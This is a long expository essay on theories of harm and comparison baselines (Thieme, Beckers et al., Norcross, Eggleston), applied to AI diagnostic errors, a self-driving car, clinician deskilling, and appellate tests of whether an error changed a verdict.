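Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* traces the problem to the assumption that every description of an act is equally suitable for comparing it with what would otherwise have happened. In his example, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his face and career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead. The punch therefore left Jack better off than he would otherwise have been. But it was also an attack, and the attack left him worse off, because if Jill had not attacked him at all, she would have left him alone.

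Thieme decides which description counts by asking whether the person's life is close enough to the best available one to be worth wanting. This question divides the outcomes the agent could have brought about into two groups. An outcome belongs in the better group if the person fares closer to how they would in the best outcome than in the worst, and in the worse group otherwise. Thieme then compares the two acts that correspond to these groups. An act harms the person if it is a way of performing the one that leaves them worse off.

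Jack could be left alone, punched or fatally shot. His life after the punch is more like the life that the shot would have cut short than like the one he would have had if left alone. The relevant choice is therefore between leaving him alone and either punching or shooting him. Punching him is a way of doing the second, which leaves him worse off, so the punch harms him. Thieme treats overdetermination by a single agent in the same way. If Al Capone shoots a rival while stepping on the detonator of a bomb, the only desirable outcome for the rival is the one in which Capone does neither, so the shot harms the rival because it is a way of shooting or bombing him.

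Whether an act counts as a benefit can depend on how bad the worst option is. Thieme describes an investor, Claire, who could keep her high quality of life by holding on to what she has. She instead buys shares that lose her a little money, while two other purchases would have ruined her. Thieme concludes that the purchase benefited her overall, because her life after the small loss is more like the best outcome than the worst. The same reasoning gives an awkward result in Dark Knight. If Phil recovers completely from the choking, it will count as a benefit, because his life will be much more like one in which Knight left him alone than like one without arms. Norcross's original version includes permanent damage to the philosopher's voice, but whether Knight harmed his victim should not depend on how that damage compares with dismemberment.

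The account so far covers only acts by a single agent, which leaves out the heart attack and the two gunmen, though Thieme expects to be able to extend it. In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2026) argues that no version of the counterfactual account can adequately handle these cases, because harm also involves grounding. Grounding is metaphysical dependence, in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as a ball is coloured in virtue of being red. It can occur without counterfactual dependence. For example, Knight attacked Phil in virtue of choking him, but he would have attacked Phil even if he had not choked him. A test based only on what would have happened otherwise misses the connection between the choking and the attack.

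### Harm in a causal model

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take a different approach. They note that philosophers who define harm in terms of causation rarely define causation itself, and they borrow a definition from work on causal models. A causal model consists of variables and of equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. For Batman's death they use five variables, each 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

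- H: Batman has a heart attack.
- C: The cannonball hits him.
- S: He dies of the heart attack. (S = H)
- K: The cannonball kills him. (K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0)
- D: He dies. (D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1)

In the actual case, H, C, S and D are 1 and K is 0, because the cannonball hits a man who is already dead. The but-for test changes H to 0 and updates the variables that depend on it. The heart attack no longer kills Batman (S = 0), but the cannonball does (K = 1), so he still dies (D = 1) and the heart attack fails the test. Beckers and colleagues also allow some variables to be held at their actual values. If H is changed to 0 but K is held at 0, neither the heart attack nor the cannonball kills Batman, and D becomes 0. The heart attack therefore caused his death, although he would have died without it.

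In general, an event rather than some alternative causes one outcome rather than another if three conditions hold. First, the event and the outcome both happened. Second, replacing the event with the alternative, while holding some set of variables at their actual values, would produce the other outcome. Third, the cause contains no unnecessary parts. If the set of variables is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

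To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues add a utility u for each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a default utility d, the level of well-being that the person could expect. Let x be what happened and o the actual outcome. The event X = x harms the person if, for some alternative x′, it meets two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: There is an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

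It strictly harms the person if, for the same alternative, it also meets a third:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′ with nothing held fixed.

H1 requires the outcome to be worse than the person could expect. Under this definition, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping his golf clubs, provided that Robin had no reason to expect them. H2 requires the event to have caused that outcome instead of a better one, and one may hold facts fixed when testing this. Under H3, the event is not strict harm if the alternative would really have left the person even worse off.

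If Batman could expect to stay alive, the heart attack meets all three conditions. It meets H3 because dying of the cannonball would have been no better or worse. A later shot at the corpse is not a problem either. It is not part of the cause of death, because the first shot is a cause by itself if we hold fixed that the later one killed nobody.

### The car that steers into a fence

An example about a self-driving car shows how harm differs from strict harm. The car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway and will hit it within 8 seconds. By the manufacturer's standard, the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. Beckers and colleagues value no injury at 1, the injury from the fence at 0.5 and the injury from a collision at 0, and take 1 as the default.

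| What the car does | Hits the fence | Hits the stationary car | Value for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence (actual) | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | No | Yes | 0 |
| Does nothing, holding fixed that it does not hit the stationary car | No | No | 1 |
| Alerts Bob, if he can avoid the crash | No | No | 1 |

The manufacturer allowed the car only to steer into the fence or do nothing. H1 holds because the outcome of 0.5 is below the default of 1. For H2, we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. Bob would then have been uninjured if the car had done nothing, so steering into the fence caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed Bob. But H3 fails because, without holding that fact fixed, doing nothing would have led to an outcome of 0. The harm was therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified because doing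 nothing would have strictly harmed Bob.

Bob says that the car should have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved into the oncoming traffic and back into his own lane, avoiding both the fence and the stationary car. If the model includes this option and Bob is right about his driving, the comparison outcome is 1 with nothing held fixed. H3 now holds, because 0.5 ≤ 1, and the car strictly harmed him, even though the crash itself is the same. If Bob is wrong and would have hit the stationary car, the outcome after an alert would have been 0, and adding the option does not make the harm strict.

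Bob and the manufacturer thus disagree about which options to include and about how well Bob would have driven. The definition does not settle either dispute, and Beckers and colleagues do not intend it to. But an investigator can use it to decide what to check, such as whether the software could have issued an alert and how quickly drivers react in practice.

Strict harm also distinguishes the choking from the rescue. Knight could have left Phil alone, which would have been better for him with nothing held fixed, so Knight strictly harmed him. The rescuer had no way to leave the pedestrian unhurt, so dislocating her shoulder was at most a non-strict harm. But someone could add a gentler rescue to the model, just as Bob added the alert. Beckers and colleagues discuss Seana Shiffrin's example, in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. They conclude that reasonable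 people may disagree about whether Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm, and about the default for someone who is drowning.

### What one may hold fixed

Holding facts fixed is also the most questionable part of the definition. In the two-option version of the fence case, H2 compares Bob with a driver whose car neither steers away nor hits the obstacle in front of it, a result that no action open to the car would have produced. H3 partly corrects for this because it depends on what would really have happened, but it cannot help when the real alternative is equally bad.

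Beckers and colleagues give an example of this themselves, in which someone must choose which of two children will live and regards the loss of either as equally terrible. Suppose the person saves the first child. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch the choice to the second, both children live. On their account, the choice therefore strictly harms the person who makes it, and so would the opposite choice. Beckers and colleagues present this as a difference from the counterfactual account, on which the choice does no harm. The difference is hard to see as an advantage, since the person had no better option.

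For a given alternative, and leaving the default aside, strict harm differs from counterfactual harm only when the alternative would have left the person exactly as well off. A small change in the alternative can therefore change whether an event counts as strict harm. Immerman points out that it would be strange if killing someone who was about to die in exactly the same way harmed them gravely, while killing them slightly less painfully did not harm them at all. Similarly, the heart attack strictly harmed Batman if the cannonball would have been just as painful, but if the cannonball would have been slightly more painful, the heart attack harmed him without strictly harming him.

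Johansson and Risberg define harm in terms of negative influence on well-being. Carlson and colleagues think preemption shows that no purely counterfactual test can capture that influence. The definition fits the choking and the heart attack, but an investigator still needs a way to tell which events had the influence, and a causal model at least offers a procedure.

### Two readers who make the same mistake

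Suppose a hospital has two AI systems read every scan, neither with access to the other's report. Both miss a patient's tumour, and she lives 2 years instead of the 20 she would have lived with timely treatment. Whether either error made a difference by itself depends on how the hospital combines the reports.

In one hypothetical case, two AI systems both miss a patient's tumour, and she dies 18 years earlier than she would have with a correct diagnosis. If the hospital calls a patient back only when both systems flag a tumour, the errors overdetermine the outcome, because either one alone would have sent her home. On the counterfactual comparative account, each error then did her no harm, although she lost 18 years. If the hospital calls a patient back when at least one system flags a tumour, a correct report from either would have saved her. Each error then did her 18 years of harm, and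 adding the two figures gives 36, twice what she lost. The harm assigned to each error therefore depends on the hospital's rule, even though the two reports and the patient's death are the same in both cases.

When both systems have to flag the tumour, the main repairs agree fairly well. Plural harm implies that the two errors together deprived the patient of 18 years. Immerman can count them as a harmful set. In a causal model, neither error is a cause by itself, because when testing one error, we may hold the other system's report fixed only at its actual value, which was wrong. Correcting both reports does change the outcome, so the two errors are jointly the cause. In an earlier conference paper, also called *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe each event in such a combination as part of a cause. If the patient could expect timely treatment, the two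 errors together strictly harmed her. These accounts don't determine how much each vendor owes, which courts decide under their own rules.

When one correct report would have been enough to save the patient, the errors resemble the two injections that were harmless until they mixed. Each error is a cause by itself, so the pair includes more than is needed for a cause. Under both the simple version of plural harm and the causal model, the errors therefore did not harm her as a pair, although each harmed her separately. This result is odd because both errors were necessary for her death, but it does not excuse either vendor.

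The same analysis applies to a system and a radiologist, as long as she reads the scan before she sees the system's report. If she sees the report first and is persuaded by it, the two mistakes are no longer independent. She would have flagged the tumour if the system had, so under either rule the patient lost all 18 years because of the system's error. Two systems can also share a source of error. If one vendor trained both on scans in which somebody had mislabelled this type of tumour as harmless, and both would otherwise have found it, the labelling mistake passes the ordinary but-for test. An investigator who discovers that mistake can trace the whole loss to it without a theory of plural harm.

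Version B is harder because only one mistake occurred. The radiologist relied on the system's report, so she never made her own mistake. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar case in which a military drone bombs what may be a rebel camp but turns out to be a camp of refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill. The researchers think the drone harmed the refugees even though all of them would have died anyway, and their definition supports this in the same way as it does for the heart attack.

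In version B, whether the hospital's use of the system harmed the patient depends on how one describes what the radiologist did not do. Suppose a variable in the model records whether the radiologist misses the tumour in a reading of her own. Its actual value is 0, because she never made such a reading. If one holds it at 0 and removes the system, nobody misses the tumour and the patient gets her treatment, so using the system harmed her. Suppose instead that the variable records whether the radiologist finds the tumour. Its actual value is also 0, but if one holds it there and removes the system, nobody finds the tumour and the patient dies at the same time as she actually did, so using the system did not harm her. This ambiguity does not arise for the drone, because its bombs killed the refugees directly, whereas the patient died because nobody stopped the tumour.

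## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

The radiologist's hypothetical mistake in version B is hard to assess partly because nobody has settled what should replace the AI system's false report in the comparison. At least five comparison cases are possible, and people who disagree about whether an AI error was harmful may have different ones in mind.

### Five comparison cases

- The same system without the error: the system reports the tumour.
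- No AI at all: the hospital never installed the system.
- An unaided human: the radiologist reads this scan alone on the same day.
- Ordinary professional practice: a competent department handles the scan in the usual way.
- The best system available: the hospital uses the most accurate product on the market.

The missed tumour example needs more detail to show how these comparisons can give different results. Suppose that a correct report would have given the patient 18 more years of life in versions A and B. The hospital installed the system because scans were waiting three months for a reader, and after that wait no treatment would have saved her. Most competent radiologists would have found the tumour in time, although the one on duty in version B would not have. The patient also had a scan a year earlier, when doctors could still have cured her in all four versions. The best system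 available would have picked up signs on that scan that were too faint for any radiologist to see.

The table shows what the patient lost relative to each comparison case. "Warning" means time when she would have known about her illness and could have planned.

| Comparison case | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system without the error | 18 years of life | 18 years of life | Months of warning | A few hours |
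| No AI at all | Some months of warning | Nothing | Some months of warning | Nothing (she gained 18 years) |
| Unaided human | 18 years of life | Nothing | Months of warning | A few hours at most |
| Ordinary professional practice | 18 years of life | 18 years of life | Months of warning | A few hours at most |
| Best system available | 18 years of life | 18 years of life | 18 years of life | A year's head start on treatment |

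Comparing the outcome with what would have happened after a correct report shows whether this mistake was harmful, because only the report changes and the hospital and its staff stay the same. Comparing it with what would have happened without any AI shows whether deploying the system harmed this patient. In version D, the system's mistake delayed her care by a few hours, but she is alive because the hospital had the system. Without it, her scan would have waited in the queue until it was too late.

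Comparing the outcome with the unaided reading shows whether relying on the system for this scan was harmful, which matters to a hospital deciding which scans to give it. Comparing it with ordinary practice shows whether the patient did worse than she would have in a competent department. Comparing it with the best system available helps show whether the hospital's choice of product was defensible, but that also depends on the price, what the hospital knew when it bought the system, and how its other patients fared.

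In version A, the hospital could truthfully say that installing the system did not shorten the patient's life, and her family could truthfully say that the false report shortened it by 18 years.

### What a comparison case should hold fixed

Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* proposes three requirements for a good baseline. One is to hold outside factors constant. If a treatment slows a disease without stopping it, the patient ends up worse off than before, but the disease caused the decline. Another is to replace the event with something neutral, so that people cannot excuse what they did by saying they would otherwise have done something worse.

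The third requirement is to keep harm separate from obligation. Immerman imagines a parent who throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The parent ought to throw the rock, so comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the parent had done their duty implies that the rock did not harm the dog, even though it injured the dog.

This counts against using ordinary professional practice as a test of harm. Suppose that most competent radiologists would have missed the tumour, but the one on duty was unusually good and would have found it. Compared with ordinary practice, the patient lost nothing when the hospital relied on the system, but she would have been cured if it had left the scan to its radiologist. Meeting the professional standard would not show that the hospital did her no harm. Immerman makes a similar point about a police officer who answers a complaint of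 harm by saying that he was only doing what he was supposed to do, which sounds as if he is excusing the harm rather than denying it.

Immerman thinks these requirements favour the comparison with doing nothing. For an AI system, however, "nothing" could mean that it returned no report on this scan, in which case the radiologist would have read the scan that day. It could also mean that the hospital never had the system, in which case the scan would have waited three months.

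### Norcross's contextualism

Alastair Norcross, who devised the Dark Knight case, thinks no single comparison is correct. On his contextualist account, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have. Which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation. A major factor is salience, which is roughly how much the people talking are focusing on an alternative.

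Norcross illustrates this with an imaginary will in which his father leaves him half of an estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. In a conversation about how he had planned to invest the whole estate, it may be true that the will harmed him, while in one about how badly he treated his father, it may be true that the will benefited him. Norcross regards comparative facts as fundamental, such as the fact that the will left him worse off than one alternative and better off than another.

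The philosopher Ben Eggleston replied in *Some Acts Really Harm* (*Utilitas*, 2025) that some acts harm people without any such qualification. One of his objections is that, if Norcross is right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." To Eggleston this sounds as false as saying the same about whether the act took place in Colorado. People understand that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, but they do not treat "harm" that way. Contextualism also implies that someone who knew everything about an act and its effects might still have to study the conversation where a claim of harm was made to find out whether it was true.

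The two philosophers also disagree about a case in which a scientist is about to inflict agony on a victim and lets a visitor intervene by pressing one of a hundred buttons. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it. The visitor presses 99. Norcross thinks that she harmed the victim, since she could have pressed 0. Eggleston thinks that she benefited the victim very slightly and behaved monstrously. He then adds eleven buttons, most of which would make the pain worse than if she pressed nothing. If pressing 99 still counts as harm, that verdict is even harder to believe. If it now counts as a benefit, the verdict has changed only because the scientist added options that nobody used.

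A hospital that installs a mediocre AI system when a much better one costs the same is in a position somewhat like the visitor's. On Eggleston's approach, we can say that the system benefited patients compared with having no system, and still criticise the hospital for its choice. If we judged harm against the best available system, our judgement of the hospital's system could change whenever a vendor released a better one.

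Eggleston is persuasive about how people use the word "harm", but he doesn't settle which alternative to compare the outcome with. He accepts that Dark Knight refutes the counterfactual account that uses the closest world without the act. He defends two other comparisons equally, one with the agent inactive and one with the agent absent. These give the same result for the buttons but different results for the missed tumour. In version A, if the system had been inactive, it would have returned no report and the radiologist would have found the tumour that day, so the patient lost 18 years by that comparison. If the system had been absent, the scan would have stayed in the queue, so the patient lost only some months of warning.

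Investigators can avoid much of this dispute by writing down the comparison. Whether "The false report left her 18 years worse off than a reading by the radiologist that day would have" is true does not depend on the context in which someone says it. Stating the comparison is not enough for a court, because it has to decide whether to award damages, and that decision should not depend on which alternative the better lawyer emphasized.

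### A default action or a default utility

A computer program that has to take harm into account needs an explicit comparison too. There are two main proposals for fixing one.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead, and it leaves the choice of default to the user of the formula. One would naturally compare a medicine with a placebo to find out whether it is harmful, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy. The first three rows of the table correspond to three default actions or events: a correct report, not installing the system, and leaving the scan to the radiologist.

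Beckers and colleagues instead use their default utility as the threshold for harm. In their example, Batman considers tipping his waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default is the waiter's well-being with the tip, so Batman harms him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is the waiter's well-being without one, so Batman merely fails to benefit him. The act, the money and its value to the waiter can be the same in both places. Similarly, Robin might have a claim to the golf clubs if he had caddied for Batman for years and received a new set at the start of every season.

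A default action can handle the tip equally well, since tipping can be the default in one country and not in the other. The proposals give different results in an example that Beckers and colleagues use as an objection to default actions. A doctor prescribes a medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, although by accident. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the guidelines recommended this medicine, then the doctor took the default action, so the difference is zero and the comparison finds no harm.

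The objection works against defaults taken from professional rules, for the same reason that Immerman's dog is a problem for comparisons with duty, but it does not rule out default actions in general. Richens and colleagues compare treatments with no treatment in their main example, and on that comparison the medicine harmed the allergic patient. For AI systems, "the approved system, operating as approved" is therefore a poor default. If a regulator has approved a system that misses one tumour in twenty, none of those misses would count as harm under that default.

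A default utility has its own problems, because it can be set too high or too low. If the default is good health, surgery that can give a dying patient only temporary relief will leave her below it even when the surgery succeeds. Such surgery does not harm her, and the causal condition in Beckers and colleagues' definition keeps it from counting as harm. Suppose instead that investigators set the default at five years of life because patients with a certain cancer usually live that long. A patient who lives six years after a false report, but would have lived 20 without it, is above the default, so the report cannot count as harm even though it shortened her life by 14 years.

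### The family and the hospital

Beckers and colleagues also describe a dispute over a brain scan. An AI system that is more accurate overall than human readers overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies without surgery. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably be alive if a human had made the diagnosis. The family concludes that the system harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy.

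Beckers and colleagues suggest treating this as a disagreement about the default utility. That fits the family's side, since they think the patient could expect to survive an operable tumour, but it fits the hospital's side less well. The hospital would have to set the default no higher than the utility of an early death from an untreated tumour to escape the conclusion this way, and that is not what it tells patients to expect. Its argument is about which alternatives to consider. If the only alternatives are those in which the same system reads the same scan in the same way, the outcome could not have been better.

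Suppose that the system finds 95 of every 100 operable tumours and human readers find 90. The hospital's policy then saves five more patients in every hundred, but it may still have harmed some patients. Human readers might have found some of the five tumours that the system missed, and the hospital has conceded that they probably would have found this one. The family can therefore be right that the policy harmed this patient even if the hospital is right to have adopted it, just as a doctor can be right to prescribe a medicine that injures a patient with a rare allergy. Neither definition determines whether the hospital should compensate the family.

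### When AI becomes normal practice

Ordinary professional practice changes over time, so a comparison with it changes too. In law, the comparison is with the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, describes this standard as the skill and care to expect from a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty in similar circumstances. In *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, also from 2026, radiologists suggest that diagnosis with AI may eventually become the standard, so failing to use it could be a breach of duty. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that adopting a poorly validated tool too early could also be negligent.

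In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that English law should require doctors to use an AI tool that is more accurate on average only when regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its scope and limits to judge when to trust it. Once the tool's use is established, professional custom may replace formal endorsement. One reason for Berz's caution is that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. For the same reason, the table needs separate rows for the unaided human and for ordinary practice.

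If AI-assisted reading becomes the standard, a patient whose tumour a radiologist misses unaided may be able to complain that the hospital used no AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best evidence that the lack of AI could matter, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden called MASAI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 with the standard double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. AI-supported reading still missed about a fifth of cancers, so a patient could not assume that it would have caught hers. Comparing her outcome with the likely result under the new standard would therefore still differ from comparing it with the result of a correct report.

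Some evidence suggests that AI advice already affects what people consider reasonable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor gave either a standard or a non-standard dose, and an AI system had recommended one or the other. US participants rated the non-standard dose 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness on average when the AI had recommended it, and 4.74 when the doctor had overruled the AI to give it. German physicians also rated it significantly lower when the doctor had overruled the AI, but German laypeople's ratings did not differ significantly. Participants judged a short story online, in 2023 and 2024. Their judgements concern only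 fault, because they were told to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the patient's decline.

### When people lose the skill

Unaided human performance can also change. If radiologists get worse at reading scans alone because they rely on AI, they will gradually miss more of the tumours that the AI misses. The AI makes the same mistakes as before, but fewer of them leave a patient worse off than an unaided reading would have.

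Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and AI can point out possible growths. Sánchez discusses a study of examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the drop. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

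*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after, but the increase from before to after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients and other factors. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

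The results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the earlier study tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while theirs tested doctors who no longer had it. Skill might fall while doctors have AI and recover when they lose it. Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors. Lasting loss of skill has therefore not been established, though hospitals should check for it.

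If the loss of skill is real, an investigator has to decide which unaided doctor to use for comparison. For a single mistake, it should be the doctor as she was that day, because she would otherwise have read the scan. For the decision to deploy the system, it should be the doctor as she would have been if the hospital had never installed it. The loss of skill then counts as a harm of deployment, and a vendor cannot defend the system's overall record by pointing out that the radiologists who depend on it would now do no better without it.

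Either comparison requires data that hospitals can easily fail to collect. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance directly, both with and without AI. A hospital could record how well its radiologists read scans before it installs a system, then have them read a sample unaided at regular intervals.

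## How courts decide whether an error changed the result

Appeal courts were making comparisons like these long before hospitals had AI, and they cannot observe what would otherwise have happened either. When a trial contains a legal mistake, they have to decide whether the verdict can stand. American courts once came close to ordering a new trial after every mistake. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the US Supreme Court recalled that criminal trials had become "a game for sowing reversible error in the record". Congress had responded in 1919 by telling federal courts to disregard technical errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights".

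Courts have since developed several tests of prejudice. They differ in who bears the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be, and whether the proof concerns the error's effect on the result or its influence on the decision.

### Blaming one's own lawyer

Defendants who claim they lost their case because their lawyer was incompetent must meet the test the US Supreme Court set in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida. His lawyer, who thought the case was hopeless, did not look for character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination before the sentencing hearing, and the judge sentenced Washington to death.

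The court held that a defendant in this position must prove that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. It defined a reasonable probability as one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". The defendant need not prove that the errors more likely than not changed the outcome. The justices thought that standard was too strict, because a trial without a competent lawyer lacks one of the safeguards that make its result reliable. But it is not enough to show that the errors had some conceivable effect on the outcome, because almost everything a lawyer does would meet that test.

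Washington lost. Fourteen friends, neighbours and relatives had signed statements saying they would have testified for him, and a psychiatrist and a psychologist had found him under considerable stress. The court thought this evidence would have made little difference, given how brutal the murders were. It might even have made things worse, since the prosecution could probably have answered it with his criminal record. The justices therefore considered how the hearing would have gone with both the missing evidence and the prosecution's response to it.

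### When the prosecution has to prove that the error was harmless

In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the US Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the state. Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale were on trial for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender, and the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that they must be guilty because they had not testified. California's constitution allowed such comments at the time, but the Supreme Court ruled soon afterwards that they violated the federal constitution. Chapman and Teale argued that any violation of a constitutional right should lead to a new trial. The court disagreed, but held that a conviction can survive such a violation only if the state, as the party that benefited from the error, proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, meaning that it did not contribute to the verdict.

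The state could not prove this. The evidence against Chapman and Teale was reasonably strong, but fair-minded jurors who had not heard the comments might well have acquitted them. If judges cannot tell whether an error mattered, the defendant loses under *Strickland*, but the state loses under *Chapman*.

*Kotteakos* deals with errors that do not violate the constitution. Prosecutors had charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, although their evidence showed at least eight, and most of the participants had no connection to each other. The court rejected the government's argument that this error was harmless if there was enough evidence to convict each defendant in a separate trial. It held that a conviction must be reversed if the judges cannot say "with fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the verdict, or if they are left in grave doubt about it. The justices set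 no general presumption about who bears the burden, because they thought that should depend on the nature of the error. The court had previously excused the same mistake in a trial involving two conspiracies and four people, where jurors were less likely to confuse the evidence against different defendants.

### Errors that nobody objected to

A defendant who does not object to a mistake at the trial can still raise it on appeal, but on worse terms. Under the federal "plain error" rule, as *United States v. Marcus* (2010) sets it out, the defendant has to show that:

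- there was an error;
- the error was clear or obvious;
- it affected the defendant's substantial rights, which ordinarily means a reasonable probability that it affected the outcome; and
- it seriously affected the fairness, integrity or public reputation of judicial proceedings.

Even then, the appeal court has discretion over whether to correct it.

A jury convicted Glenn Marcus of forced labour and sex trafficking for conduct between January 1999 and October 2001. The laws he was accused of breaking took effect in October 2000, but nobody told the jury that it could not convict him for what he did before then. The appeal court ordered a new trial because it was possible, however unlikely, that the jurors had relied only on the earlier conduct. The Supreme Court held that a bare possibility was not enough. It observed that the appeal court's approach would give a defendant a new trial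 even if the evidence covered a few days before the law took effect and several years of identical conduct afterwards. It sent the case back for the appeal court to apply the correct test.

*United States v. Dominguez Benitez* (2004) applied the rule to a guilty plea. Carlos Dominguez Benitez pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in the hope of a sentence below the ten-year minimum. The judge did not warn him that he could not withdraw his plea if the court rejected the prosecution's recommendations. His criminal record turned out to make him ineligible for a shorter sentence, and he got ten years. The Supreme Court required him to show a reasonable probability that he would not have pleaded guilty if the judge had given the warning. That looked unlikely, because he had told the court that he did not intend to go to trial, the police had his confession, and the written plea agreement, which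 had been read to him in Spanish, contained the same warning.

A court can also use general knowledge to decide whether an error changed the result. In *Greer v. United States* (2021), a jury had convicted a man of possessing a gun as a felon, but the judge had not told the jurors that they had to find he knew he was a felon. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because people with a felony record usually know about it, and Greer had not suggested that he would have presented evidence that he didn't.

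### The English "highly likely" rule

In England and Wales, people can challenge the lawfulness of public authorities' decisions through judicial review. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. In practice, the authority has to persuade the court of this. The court can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest.

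Suppose a council uses an AI system to assess housing applications, and the system misreads an applicant's income and rejects her. If she had also not lived in the area long enough to qualify, the council would almost certainly have rejected her anyway, and the court will normally refuse a remedy. The outcome is much less certain if the council would have had to weigh her medical needs against those of other families. A judge who tries to predict that decision can easily end up deciding what the council should have done. In *Plan B Earth* (2020), a challenge to the expansion of Heathrow airport, the Court of Appeal warned judges against straying into the merits of a decision when they assess whether an error changed the result.

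The rule sets a higher standard for the authority than the balance of probabilities, but a lower one than the old approach, under which judges usually refused a remedy only if the same outcome was inevitable. Parliament changed the result of some cases by lowering the certainty required, without changing what public authorities may lawfully do.

### One faulty transcript

The importance of the burden and the threshold is easiest to see when everything else stays the same. Suppose police use an AI system to transcribe a recorded phone call. The suspect says "I wasn't there", but the transcript reads "I was there". The jury reads the transcript without hearing the recording and convicts him of burglary. The other evidence against him is that a neighbour thought she recognised him and police found a stolen watch in his flat. The appeal judges believe there is a 30% chance that the jury would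 have acquitted him with a correct transcript.

The table shows how the same 30% would probably affect the result under different federal rules, depending on how the mistake came before the court. Judges do not use such figures, and none of these tests has an official percentage.

| How the mistake comes before the court | What the rule requires | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The defence objected, and using the transcript violated a constitutional right (*Chapman*) | The prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict | New trial |
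| The defence objected, and using the transcript broke an ordinary rule of evidence (*Kotteakos*) | The judges must have fair assurance that the error did not substantially sway the verdict | New trial |
| The defence lawyer incompetently failed to check the transcript (*Strickland*) | The defendant must show a reasonable probability of a different result | Probably a new trial |
| Nobody objected (*Marcus*) | The defendant must show the same probability, an obvious error and a serious effect on the fairness or reputation of the proceedings | Uncertain |
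| The defence finds new evidence after the trial | The defendant must usually show that a different result was more likely than not | Conviction stands |

At 60%, the defendant could meet even the last of these requirements. At 5%, he would probably lose under every rule except *Chapman*, where a small chance can still amount to a reasonable doubt. The English rule, if it applied to trials, would probably allow a remedy at 30% but not at 5%.

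Which side has the burden of proof can decide the case, even if the standard of proof is the same. Suppose the recording has disappeared and the judges think it equally likely that the transcript changed the verdict and that it didn't. The defendant loses if he has to prove that the transcript more likely than not changed the verdict, but wins if the prosecution has to prove that it more likely than not made no difference.

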